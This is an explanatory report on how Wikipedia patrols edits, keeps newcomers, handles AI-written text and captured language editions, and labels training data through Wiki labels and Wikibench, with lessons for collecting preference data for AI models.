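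The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, has since moved from ORES to newer models that predict whether an edit will be reverted. These models can learn from the site's edit history, so volunteers don't need to label thousands of edits in each language. But if flags make patrollers more likely to revert an edit, past reverts partly reflect what earlier models flagged. A new model trained on them could learn the old model's mistakes as if they were human judgements. Having people occasionally review a sample of edits without seeing the flags or who made the edits would help detect this.

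### The newcomers who left

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. One explanation was that later newcomers were worse, in which case more reverts would have been a sign of healthy quality control. Halfaker and colleagues tested this by sampling 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers read each newcomer's first session of edits without seeing the date and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying but failing to be useful, and people making valuable contributions.

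The raters often disagreed about the exact group, so the researchers combined the first two and the last two. In a test with five raters, 93.6% of ratings then matched the group's judgement. The share of well-meaning newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. What happened to those newcomers changed much more:

| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
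|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Retention did not recover in the following years. Halfaker and colleagues ran a regression on 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, controlling for when they joined and how much they edited in their first session. The odds of staying were 39% lower for newcomers who had an edit reverted and 55% lower for those whose work was deleted along with an article.

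These figures are good evidence that rejection discourages people, but first-session reverts can explain only a small part of the fall in retention. The share of well-meaning newcomers who were reverted in their first session rose by 12 percentage points. About a quarter of well-meaning newcomers had been staying, so even if all the additional people reverted had left, retention would have dropped by only about three points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles and later reverts probably account for some of the rest, and the less friendly atmosphere may too. In the regression, people who joined later were also less likely to stay, even after accounting for rejection.

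The evidence against the software itself is mixed. Semi-automatic tools and bots accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 and 40% in 2010. In the regression, a revert made with a tool reduced a well-meaning newcomer's odds of staying by a further 88%, but the margin of error is 3% to 99%. In a much larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, the further reduction was about half. That estimate is more precise, but the sample includes vandals.

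The tools changed how editors treated newcomers. Wikipedia encourages newcomers to discuss a revert on the article's talk page. When newcomers did this, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from 67% in 2005. Users of Twinkle, which adds shortcuts to the normal website, replied 53% of the time, and users of Huggle replied 7% of the time. Another 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot, which could not answer.

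Huggle is built for speed, and people who choose it may be less inclined to talk. But it only lets them approve or reject an edit, while an editor working by hand can also fix a clumsy sentence or add a missing source. Halfaker and colleagues thought most rejected newcomers had misunderstood the site's norms, so many of their edits might have been worth repairing.

An earlier analysis of 400,000 revisions found that reverts strongly discouraged people but still led to more good work overall. The damage was greatest when very experienced editors reverted beginners. This suggests using the bots only for obvious vandalism and having people explain their decisions when a beginner has made an honest mistake.

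### Awards, invitations and prompts

Halfaker and colleagues also found that well-meaning newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying. That doesn't prove the messages made them stay, because people who keep editing have more opportunities to receive one. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing recipients at random.

The best-known experiment involved barnstars, informal awards that editors give one another. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars to a random half of 200 editors from the most productive 1%. Over the next 90 days, the recipients did 60% more work than the others. In 2014, the same researchers ran a follow-up that included less active editors, the people a project most needs to keep. Awards again increased the work of highly productive editors but not of less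 active ones, and less active recipients were somewhat less likely to stay.

Gallus had more success with awards for newcomers. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017) covers about 4,000 new editors on German Wikipedia, some of whom were chosen at random to receive a public award. In the following month, recipients were 20% more likely than the others to remain active, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The award cost almost nothing and had no monetary value. It may have worked where barnstars for less active editors didn't because newcomers may still be deciding whether they belong.

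Help from other people also seems to keep newcomers editing. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) randomly chose which promising newcomers to invite to the Teahouse, a page on English Wikipedia where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. Invited newcomers were more likely to keep editing in both the short and long term, whether they had started with many edits or few. Thanking editors had a smaller effect: Matias and colleagues organised volunteers to thank editors in four other languages, which raised the share who returned within two weeks by about two percentage points.

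Teaching people through software has been less successful. Narayan and colleagues (2017) evaluated The Wikipedia Adventure, a game-like tutorial. Players liked it, but newcomers invited to play contributed no more than those who weren't. Warncke-Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a homepage that suggested easy tasks to newcomers in 27 language editions of Wikipedia, and found modest gains that varied with the newcomer's circumstances.

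Prompting people while they edit may help more than a course beforehand. The Wikimedia Foundation tested a reminder that appears when someone adds text without a source. People who saw it were 2.2 times as likely to publish an edit that included a source and was not reverted within 48 hours. This figure measures the quality of the edit, not whether the person stayed, but a newcomer whose edit is not reverted has one less reason to leave.

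Together, the experiments support giving personal recognition and help, though the effects were moderate. No one has directly replicated the newcomer award experiment or the Teahouse trial, so the figures may not apply to other projects.

### Who writes the text that people read

Even with better retention, a small share of editors would probably still write most of what people read. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky and colleagues credited an editor each time a reader viewed a word that editor had added, so text that survived in popular articles counted most and vandalism that others quickly removed counted for little. The 10% of editors who made the most edits supplied 86% of the words viewed, and the top 0.1%, about 4,200 people, supplied 44%.

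In *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017), Matei and Britt estimated that 1% of editors had produced about 77% of the content in the site's first ten years. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, which weighted words by readership, but both show that contributions are heavily concentrated even after discounting trivial edits.

The number of people matters as much as their share. A core of 4,200 includes many who disagree with one another, and thousands of others can challenge what they write. In the Aya project, one person wrote everything in Zulu. Some smaller Wikipedias have had a similar problem, when a handful of editors gained control of the whole edition.

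Concentration also affects who writes the rules. Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors accepted 12% of proposed policies in 2005, but about 7% from 2006 onwards. They were also more likely to reject changes to existing rules when newcomers proposed them. This makes it hard for newcomers to change a system that rejects their work, though long-serving editors may well have better judgement about policy.

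### From a placeholder to a ban on AI text

Chatbot-written articles are a harder problem for patrollers than insults, because they can be neat and have convincing references but make false claims. One analysis of about 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 found that AI had helped to write around 5%. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete obviously AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion.

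The first general guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, said only that editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support for the change in a discussion among more than 40 editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors.

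The ban has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the corrections and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026. Its translators must know both languages and check the result carefully, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the English ban was still in force in late October.

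Software now helps enforce these rules before publication. An edit filter has checked for signs of AI text on English Wikipedia since December 2025, and another has checked for AI-supplied citations since September 2026. The site also warns people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. This warning became standard on English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026 and in the other languages two weeks later. It should catch people who don't know the rules, but anyone can avoid it by retyping the text or removing the traces.

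林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that even a very high score from an AI detector is not sufficient grounds for fast deletion. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup therefore treat suspicious wording as a reason to check whether the sources support the text and what else the same person has added.

林 gives the example of an AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French works, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. A reader who checked only that the references existed would have missed the problem, but a volunteer who opened them could remove the passage without knowing who or what had written it.

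Wikipedia can enforce its ban on chatbot writing partly by enforcing its older rules about sources. OpenAssistant's moderators couldn't do this, because its contributors gave advice, jokes and opinions without references. A well-written chatbot answer could be acceptable except that the project wanted human writing. In a project that collects preferences, a person who asks a chatbot which answer is better leaves no text to examine.

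### Using these methods for preference data

Ranking items for review would work for preference data with some changes. A project could score votes by how quickly the voter answered, whether they contradicted their own earlier vote, and how they did on test items. Volunteers could then review the most suspicious 10% first. The score should not count disagreement with the majority as suspicious.

The flagging study also suggests hiding the score from reviewers, because it may sway them, and having them review a random sample of the votes scored as safe. Without that sample, there would be no way to find out what the score misses. Votes should not be deleted automatically, whatever their score. A threshold that is useful for patrol would throw away four good contributions for every bad one, based on Wikipedia's figures.

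Recognising new contributors should transfer more easily, since a project can thank someone for careful work without deciding whether their preferences are correct. For example, it could give an award after a person's first 20 thoughtful comparisons. Awards for the largest totals are riskier, because the barnstar experiments suggest that they would lead the most active contributors to do even more, which would increase contributor skew.

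Reverting works for Wikipedia edits but not for preference votes. When a Wikipedia editor removes an insult, the previous paragraph returns, and other people can compare both versions with the sources. A preference vote has no earlier version to restore, so deleting it only leaves one judgement fewer, and if the voter was sincere, the remaining data becomes less representative. A project that recorded who cast each vote can still remove everything from a proven vandal, as OpenAssistant did, but the removal won't change a model already trained on the data.

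## Small Wikipedias controlled by a few editors

English Wikipedia's patrols work only if the people running them are honest and can read the language. Each of Wikipedia's more than 340 language editions chooses its own administrators and writes most of its own rules. In some smaller editions, a few people have done damage that ordinary patrols couldn't stop. On the Croatian edition, the administrators slanted articles about history. On the Scots edition, a teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote about a third of the articles. The Greenlandic edition filled up with machine translations that almost nobody could check.

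### How administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote far-right views. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, give the example of Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' low victim counts the same weight as historians' figures.

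The Wikimedia Foundation later hired an outside expert to assess the edition. The resulting 2021 report concluded that the group appeared to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

A biased edit is usually a small problem because anyone can revert it. The Croatian group could prevent reverts because it controlled the sanctions against editors. Administrators can block other editors, and "bureaucrats" appoint and remove administrators. "Checkusers" can see technical data, such as internet addresses, that helps expose fake accounts. The founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one of their successors was practically the only active bureaucrat. A steward, one of the elected volunteers with powers across all editions, told Kharazian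 and colleagues that another leading administrator had installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear someone in the group.

Members of the group agreed on their positions in private chats and used fake accounts to rig administrator elections. When one editor pointed out the site's far-right bias, an administrator blocked them under a rule against hate speech.

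The power to block can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose six of an edition's 20 regular editors form a group that can block others. They would lose a vote 14 to 6, but if they block or drive away nine opponents, they win 6 to 5. If the other five opponents also give up, the remaining editors all agree, and a project that measured quality by agreement would give the edition a perfect score.

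Outsiders heard about the problem long before anyone solved it. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, dates editors' complaints to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. In 2013, editors opened a formal discussion on Meta-Wiki, the site where people from all editions settle shared matters. The group's leader, known as Kubura, was not globally banned until November 2020. The Foundation's expert blamed the "evident failure" of this discussion process and the lack of an adequate alternative. Volunteers eventually did most of the work of removing the group.

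Some editors who had left came back, and volunteers began rewriting articles. But a newer administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that keeping vandalism out took up much of the time needed for other work, such as writing better rules.

### Why the neighbouring editions fared better

Croatian speakers can also read the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, because the languages are so similar. The Foundation's expert partly blamed the decision in the early 2000s to create separate national editions, which let editors sort themselves by political outlook. This doesn't explain why only the Croatian edition was completely taken over, so Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including five who mainly edited the Croatian edition and four who mainly edited the Serbian one.

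| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Readers' devices per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

A shortage of editors can't be the whole explanation, since the Croatian edition had about four times as many editors as the Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian one. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were less attractive targets. Both had fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had little appeal for nationalists of any country.

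The Serbian edition was as attractive a target as the Croatian one, but its editors shared power more widely. According to one of its founders, in the early days anyone who kept editing for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months became a bureaucrat. People with opposing politics therefore held the same powers. One editor remembered a roughly 50–50 split between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought the mix helped administrators intervene when disputes got out of hand.

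The Serbian edition also had written rules for removing an administrator by vote. Voters needed an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits, which made it harder to swing a vote with fake accounts. The Croatian edition's page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, and its blocking policy was still a draft in October 2022. Serbia also had a formal Wikimedia association, which had no role in deciding article content but made a takeover harder to hide.

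If a project gives powers to anyone who stays for a month, a patient group of extremists could qualify too. Kharazian and colleagues accept this but argue that openness protects a project when it also has rules that bind administrators. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. They held the interviews in English because they don't speak the languages fluently, and two former Croatian administrators who had reportedly played key roles did not respond. A founder of the Serbian edition supplied much of the account of how the two editions diverged.

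*Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"* (Bri and Bayer, 2024) adds that the theory rests on a single captured edition. Bri and Bayer note that Chinese Wikipedia kept one edition for several regions by converting automatically between scripts and adopting a policy against regional bias, and they wonder whether similar measures could have kept Serbo-Croatian editors together. But a shared edition is not immune either, since the Foundation banned several Chinese Wikipedia administrators in 2021 over fears of infiltration.

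The neighbouring Bosnian and Serbian editions have also had problems. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* reports that Bosnian historians began adding well-sourced material to the Bosnian edition in March 2021, but administrators deleted much of it, sometimes within seconds. On 30 March 2026, the Foundation banned at least six administrators and highly active editors of the Serbian edition from all its projects. Serbian magazines had accused that edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but the Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) cites an experienced editor who said that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government.

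The bans make it harder to call the Serbian edition a success, though they don't show that a single group had taken control of it. Openness and written rules probably made a complete takeover less likely without preventing bias in individual articles.

The Foundation may have good reasons to protect the people who complained, but unless it explains its decision, Serbian editors can't tell which conduct to avoid or whether the decision was fair. In the Croatian case, the Foundation published its expert's report about seven months after Kubura's ban.

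### Scots written by someone who didn't speak it

In August 2020, a Reddit user called Ultach revealed that one person had written a large part of Scots Wikipedia without being able to speak Scots, a language closely related to English. Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager* (2020) repeats Ultach's count of around 20,000 articles, or a third of the total. The editor had started at age 12 and had since become an administrator.

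Other reports give different shares. ArtsJournal's *US Teen Wrote 20,000 Wikipedia Entries In a Language They Don’t Speak* repeats a figure of 49% from the technology site Engadget. Wordsworth (2020), in *The hijacking of the Scots language*, gives a range from a fifth to a half of 60,000 articles. A third best fits the reported counts, since 20,000 is a third of 60,000, while 49% would be about 29,000 articles.

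The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) reports that some Scots speakers had been pointing out for years that something was wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Scots Wikipedia*, the journalist Jane C. Hu compared the site in 2014 to a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent. Hu also found that an editor had proposed closing the site because they thought it was a joke. These outsiders could see that the text looked odd, but people who don't know Scots can't tell whether such text is badly written or normal Scots.

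One person's output need not have overwhelmed the reviewers. By the arithmetic used for Aya, if one person writes a third of the articles, the others have to review only half an article for each one they write. But Scots Wikipedia had too few people who knew the language well and could intervene. Patrol software wouldn't have helped, because it detects signs of vandalism, and these were tidy articles by an administrator.

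The repair was much harder than reverting an insult or correcting a date, because an article in false Scots may need every sentence rewritten. At 15 minutes an article, repairing 20,000 articles would take 5,000 hours, or almost two and a half years for twenty volunteers who each gave two hours a week. Deleting the articles would be much faster, but it would also remove any good work by other people.

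### Greenlandic text that nobody could read

*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the decision to close the site, which a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced on 12 September 2025. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and many contained nonsense from experimental translation programs and, later, from tools such as Google Translate. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic.

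Unlike the Scots edition, the Greenlandic edition had a qualified reviewer in charge. Its only active administrator had academic expertise in the language and kept deleting bad text. But machine translation takes far less time to produce than to check. If someone needs 30 seconds to translate and post an article, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check it, an hour of posting creates ten hours of review. The committee decided to close the edition and move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. This was probably the right decision, since speakers gained little from the site and its errors could misrepresent their language.

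Volunteers on small Wikipedia editions in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*).

Such text reaches language models because developers collect training data from the web, including Wikipedia. In English, billions of good pages would far outnumber a few thousand bad articles. In a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text available, as it is for Scots. A model trained on it learns its mistakes. People then use the model to translate more articles and post them on Wikipedia, where they become training data for the next model.

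Some direct evidence suggests that Wikipedia is a poor guide to small languages. Bri and Bayer summarise *NusaWrites*, a 2023 project in which people translated texts or wrote paragraphs in 12 Indonesian languages. The participants' writing generally had a wider vocabulary and fewer loanwords than the Wikipedia text in those languages, and some Wikipedia pages were mostly boilerplate. These comparisons cover only the text, so they don't establish how much worse a model trained on the Wikipedia text would be.

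Closing a Wikipedia edition doesn't remove its text from snapshots that developers have already downloaded. That text may also affect alignment data collected later. If a model has learned broken Greenlandic from it, volunteers who compare two of the model's answers can only choose the less broken one.

### Do early leaders entrench themselves?

The sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", from the 1910s, holds that as organisations grow, a few early members monopolise power and their interests drift away from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 wikis that had become large and complex, using complete records of each wiki's internal processes over time. Their results supported Michels.

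This evidence is much broader than a single scandal, but it comes from large wikis, so it may not apply to one with a handful of editors. It also concerns who holds power, and entrenched leaders may still run a good encyclopedia. The Croatian takeover doesn't quite fit the pattern, because the founders had become less active by 2007 and a second generation took over the powers they had stopped using. A project therefore needs to watch for leaders who become inactive as well as those who never leave.

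A small core of editors can benefit a Wikipedia. The Serbian edition began with a few educated professionals, many of them academics. The Greenlandic edition would have contained even more nonsense without its one expert administrator. Removing a core can also leave a project without enough people to run it. After the 2026 bans, three more Serbian administrators gave up their powers, and Bluerasberry and colleagues counted just ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles.

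An encyclopedia can let a few people do most of the work as long as others can overrule or remove them. This safeguard is less effective for preference data, because nobody can rewrite a prolific voter's sincere preferences. A project that collects such data would also need to limit how much any one person's votes count.

A takeover of a preference project would also be harder to prove than the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia. Outsiders could compare the Croatian article on Jasenovac with historians' work and with other language editions. If the moderators of a preference project banned everyone who liked blunt answers, the remaining votes would contain no false statements to point to. The best evidence would be the moderators' record of bans and deletions, so the project should publish it, as OpenAssistant did with its deleted messages. People outside the moderation team should hear appeals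 by a set deadline, since seven years passed between the 2013 discussion of Croatian Wikipedia and Kubura's ban.

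## Wiki labels and Wikibench: editors label data for AI tools

Wikipedia's editors also label some of the training data for the models that help them patrol by flagging suspicious edits. On a website called Wiki labels, volunteers read thousands of past edits and marked the damaging ones, with one person deciding each label. Wikibench, which researchers tried out on English Wikipedia in 2023, let several editors label the same edit, discuss it and settle on a shared answer. It also kept each person's label, so its users could see who had disagreed.

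### One edit, one labeller

Wiki labels gave each volunteer a batch of edits and asked two yes-or-no questions about each: was it damaging, and did its author act in good faith? In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined 4,407 edits from the English campaign that had answers to both questions. Only 18 had labels from more than one person, and a timing fault in the software caused those.

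Each edit had only one label, so nobody could measure how often editors agreed. Collecting a second label for 300 random edits would have added about 7% to the work and given the agreement rate to within about six percentage points. One label per edit is reasonable for training, where extra examples can make up for some random mistakes, but riskier for testing, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error.

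Volunteers were scarce, so the developers had good reason to limit the work they asked of them. In the Finnish campaign, software labelled 14,449 of the 19,991 sampled edits and left 5,542 for people, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's programmers track their work. A campaign to sort English edits by type reached 51.9% of its target of about 2,200, according to its Wikipedia page, *Labels/Edit types*.

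Volunteers on Vietnamese Wikipedia took five or six years to supply 4,916 of the 5,000 labels their campaign needed. In a discussion under *Complete viwiki edit quality campaign* (Halfak, 2016), one volunteer estimated that bots had made 50–70% of the edits and reported finding at most about five damaging edits in a hundred. At that rate, the finished dataset probably contains fewer than 250 damaging edits. A developer agreed that the sample should have excluded bots. A trial with 100 edits would have exposed the problem at the start.

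### Impossible answers and reversed edits

In 2017, a developer found 203 English edits labelled as harmless but made in bad faith, a combination that the developer said should be impossible. The form probably caused some of these labels. It asked whether an edit was damaging and then whether it was made in good faith, so a volunteer who clicked "no" twice on a harmless edit labelled it as made in bad faith. Wikimedia Phabricator records a plan to replace "yes" and "no" with descriptions such as "damaging" and "good faith". The developers also fixed a bug that recorded an unanswered good-faith question as "no".

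The developers discovered a worse fault the same year. Wiki labels had been showing "reversed diffs", in which the versions before and after an edit were swapped, so removing an insult would look like adding one. They deleted some of the labels saved during the fault, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Status Update (May 2, 2018)*. Extra voters would not have corrected the error, since they would all have seen the same wrong comparison, but volunteers who could discuss the edits with each other might have spotted it sooner.

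On Italian Wikipedia, patrollers listed a damage detector's false alarms on a shared page and within hours saw that many involved corrections to the verb "to have". The model had treated "ha", the Italian for "has", as English laughter. The developers removed the word from the model's list of informal language, and the false alarms became less of a problem.

### How Wikibench settles a label

Before building Wikibench, Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians who had used, built or tested AI tools. They wanted to discuss labels and to label edits during their normal patrols, without visiting a separate website. Wikibench therefore works inside Wikipedia:

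1. A patroller chooses an edit and labels its damage and intent, with a confidence level and an optional note.
2. The first person's answer becomes the provisional "primary label".
3. Other editors add their own labels. If someone's answer differs from the primary label, a message encourages them to discuss it.
4. A public page shows everyone's labels and notes, with a talk page for the discussion.
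5. Anyone can change the primary label, and the software notifies earlier labellers. Only the person who gave an individual label can change it.

Wikibench never sets the primary label by counting votes, following Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion", whereas OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings by formula. A table of all the edits helps people find those with few labels or strong disagreement. To measure disagreement, the software counts a confident label as 1 or −1 and a hesitant one as 0.5 or −0.5, then takes the standard deviation. Disagreement between two confident people therefore scores twice as high as disagreement between two hesitant people.

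One disputed edit in the field study added links to an article that already had too many. Two participants gave opposite damage labels, and four others joined in after finding the edit in the table. One argued that the links made the text harder to read, especially in a section that was already 80% links. Another agreed that the article was overlinked but did not think this damaged it. A third started a discussion on the edit's talk page, and five people replied.

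The participants realised that they needed a clearer definition of "damaging", so one of them opened a second discussion for the whole project. The researchers had originally defined a damaging edit only as one that causes damage. Under the new definition, labellers were to judge whether the edit made the article better or worse, and to ignore any other improvements the author could have made. An edit that made no difference was not damaging.

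The new definition narrowed the dispute, but two people could accept it and still disagree about whether extra links make an article worse. Kuo and colleagues don't report the edit's final label.

Discussion can be more useful when one person knows something the others don't. A participant in Italy saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a photograph of a Southeast Asian coffee to an article. A participant from Singapore had labelled the edit damaging and explained in a note that the company logo in the picture violated copyright. The first participant accepted this but said the claim would be very difficult to investigate properly. If the note was correct, a majority vote among people who had missed the logo would have produced the wrong label.

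### Twelve editors and 757 edits

Kuo and colleagues recruited 12 editors through Wikipedia's noticeboards, Reddit, Discord and messages to active patrollers. The editors lived in nine countries and had made between 900 and 48,000 edits each, and ten of the editors patrolled daily. The researchers offered each person $150, including $100 for a week of labelling, though some declined the money. Participants had to submit at least ten labels and join at least three discussions a day for five days.

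The group of 12 labelled 757 edits. Everyone exceeded the minimum of 50 labels, half gave more than 150, and nobody strongly dominated. Among edits added while all 12 were active, 79% received labels from at least two people. Across the whole dataset only 57% did, so about 325 edits had a label from just one person. The primary label on those edits reflected no more consensus than a label from Wiki labels.

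Kuo and colleagues don't report how often discussion changed a label, though one participant recalled that most disputes ended with somebody accepting the other person's argument. The researchers also don't report how often the primary label differed from the majority of individual labels. That comparison requires edits with at least three labels, because two people can only agree or tie. Since the researchers published the dataset, and Wikipedia keeps every version of its pages, someone else could probably calculate both figures.

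The participants also controlled what went into the dataset. When they found that administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view, they removed those edits so that anyone could inspect every edit in the dataset. They wrote a statement warning that the dataset did not represent ordinary edits. Under the primary labels, 61% of its edits were damaging, compared with about 4% in the sample used to test the older damage detector.

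Twelve committed patrollers don't represent Wikipedia's editors very well either. All of them had made at least 900 edits, so the group had no real beginners, who are most likely to suffer if a model mistakes clumsy edits for damaging ones.

### Testing the shared labels

To compare the two systems, Kuo and colleagues took 90 edits from Wiki labels and had at least two participants label each one in Wikibench. They chose 30 edits that the original labeller had marked as unsure, 30 whose labels conflicted with what happened to the edit on Wikipedia, and 30 others. Wikibench's primary labels differed from the old ones on 33 of the 90 edits, with 27 differing on damage, 18 on intent, and some on both. Because the researchers deliberately included difficult edits, the two systems would probably disagree less often on a random sample.

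Five other editors then spent a week discussing the 33 edits on an ordinary wiki page, without seeing either set of labels. Their conclusions matched the labels from Wikibench more often than those from Wiki labels.

This result is encouraging, but it may be due more to the extra people than to their discussion. Several independent labellers are usually more accurate than one, even if they never talk to each other. The five judges had also signed up for the same study as Wikibench's participants, so the two groups may have had similar views. A better experiment would give some edits to three people who could talk and others to three people who could not, then compare both sets of labels with the conclusions of a larger group.

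### What reverts measure

Kuo and colleagues also used Wikibench's labels to compare two models that detect damaging edits. ORES was trained on data from Wiki labels, while its replacement, Revert-Risk, was trained on past reverts. The researchers measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. ORES did so 84% of the time and Revert-Risk 79%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

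The Wikimedia Foundation had found the opposite when it tested the models on predicting reverts. Each model did better on the kind of data it was trained on, so the choice between them depends on what patrollers want to detect. In one case, somebody removed vandalism and the vandal repeatedly put it back. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the removal would be reverted, but a patroller who acted on the warning would have restored the vandalism.

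The comparison may favour ORES slightly. Participants chose many of the edits while patrolling, when they could have seen flags from ORES. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that such flags make patrollers more likely to revert an edit, and the flags could also affect how people label edits. ORES's training data may also have included some of the 90 edits from Wiki labels.

Even so, a revert is a poor substitute for a label. Editors revert edits for many reasons besides damage, and some damaging edits survive because nobody notices them. Volunteers labelled 3,897 English edits without marking themselves unsure, and 660 of those labels (17%) contradicted the edit's revert history. Votes have similar problems. People on Reddit may downvote a post that breaks no rule, and users may give a chatbot a thumbs-down because its answer was false or merely because they didn't like it.

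Past decisions make better labels when people were recording the judgement the model needs to learn. Portuguese Wikipedia's editors had long rated articles on a common quality scale, so developers could train a quality model on those ratings. Basque editors had no such records and had to label articles first. *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia* (Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues, 2021) proposes identifying the purpose of each past edit. If an edit added a citation, for example, the method treats the earlier version of the sentence as one that needed a citation. This uses more of the available information than counting every revert as a sign of damage.

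### Pressure to agree

Wikibench shows who gave each label. One participant worried that the "big guys" would set the direction and the "small guys" would follow. Another, who was sometimes unsure about patrolling decisions, found it enlightening when more experienced editors explained theirs. An outside observer would struggle to tell such learning from deference, because the less experienced person changes their label in both cases.

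People who labelled an edit from its public page could see the primary label and everyone else's answers before giving their own. Participants gave a substantial share of their labels this way, so agreement in the dataset partly reflects people reading one another's answers. Hiding the existing labels until someone had submitted their own would easily fix this. The project could then save both that first answer and any later revision, which would show how often discussion changed people's minds.

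A primary label isn't always settled. One participant said they had changed some primary labels before explaining why, mainly to get the other person's attention. A snapshot of the data taken at that moment would present one person's change as the group's decision. Projects should mark which labels people have discussed and which are still in dispute.

These risks are greater for preferences. Through discussion, people can discover that a chatbot's answer contains a false claim, or that they understood "helpful" differently. But if one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, a shared label mostly records who was more persuasive or persistent. In that case the individual labels are better data, and a project should publish them, as Wikibench did.

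### From 757 edits to 100,000 comparisons

At the field study's rate, labelling 100,000 items would take about 1,600 people working for a week each. Aya's volunteers were active for an average of only five days, so a project would probably need to recruit nearly that many. At $100 a week, paying them would cost about $160,000, and many items would still have only one label.

Full discussion takes much longer. The researchers estimated that each of the five editors who reviewed the 33 disputed edits would need about three hours, or 27 minutes of combined work per edit. This rate may be high because the editors used ordinary wiki pages, which are slower than Wikibench, and the edits were unusually contentious. But at that rate, 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers would take about 45,000 hours, and reading two long answers may take longer than checking an edit.

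Jade, an earlier Wikimedia plan for recording shared judgements of edits, raised concerns about storage. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy pilot of Jade to a small set of wikis*, a technical committee warned of "a serious problem" if people began creating a page for every edit automatically. Jade's developers replied that users should not automate bulk labelling. The committee thought local supervision would probably be enough, but Jade never went beyond testing. The developers put it on hold and decided to remove it from the test servers in April 2021, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Undeploy JADE extension from beta cluster*. Wikibench also gives every edit its own page, but a project collecting preference data could avoid the storage problem by using a separate database.

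A large project would do better to discuss a random sample of perhaps 1,000 comparisons. The first hundred or so could expose unclear instructions before volunteers label the rest. The others could serve as a test set, large enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within about three percentage points. People working independently could label the remaining 99,000 comparisons, and the project could keep their individual votes.

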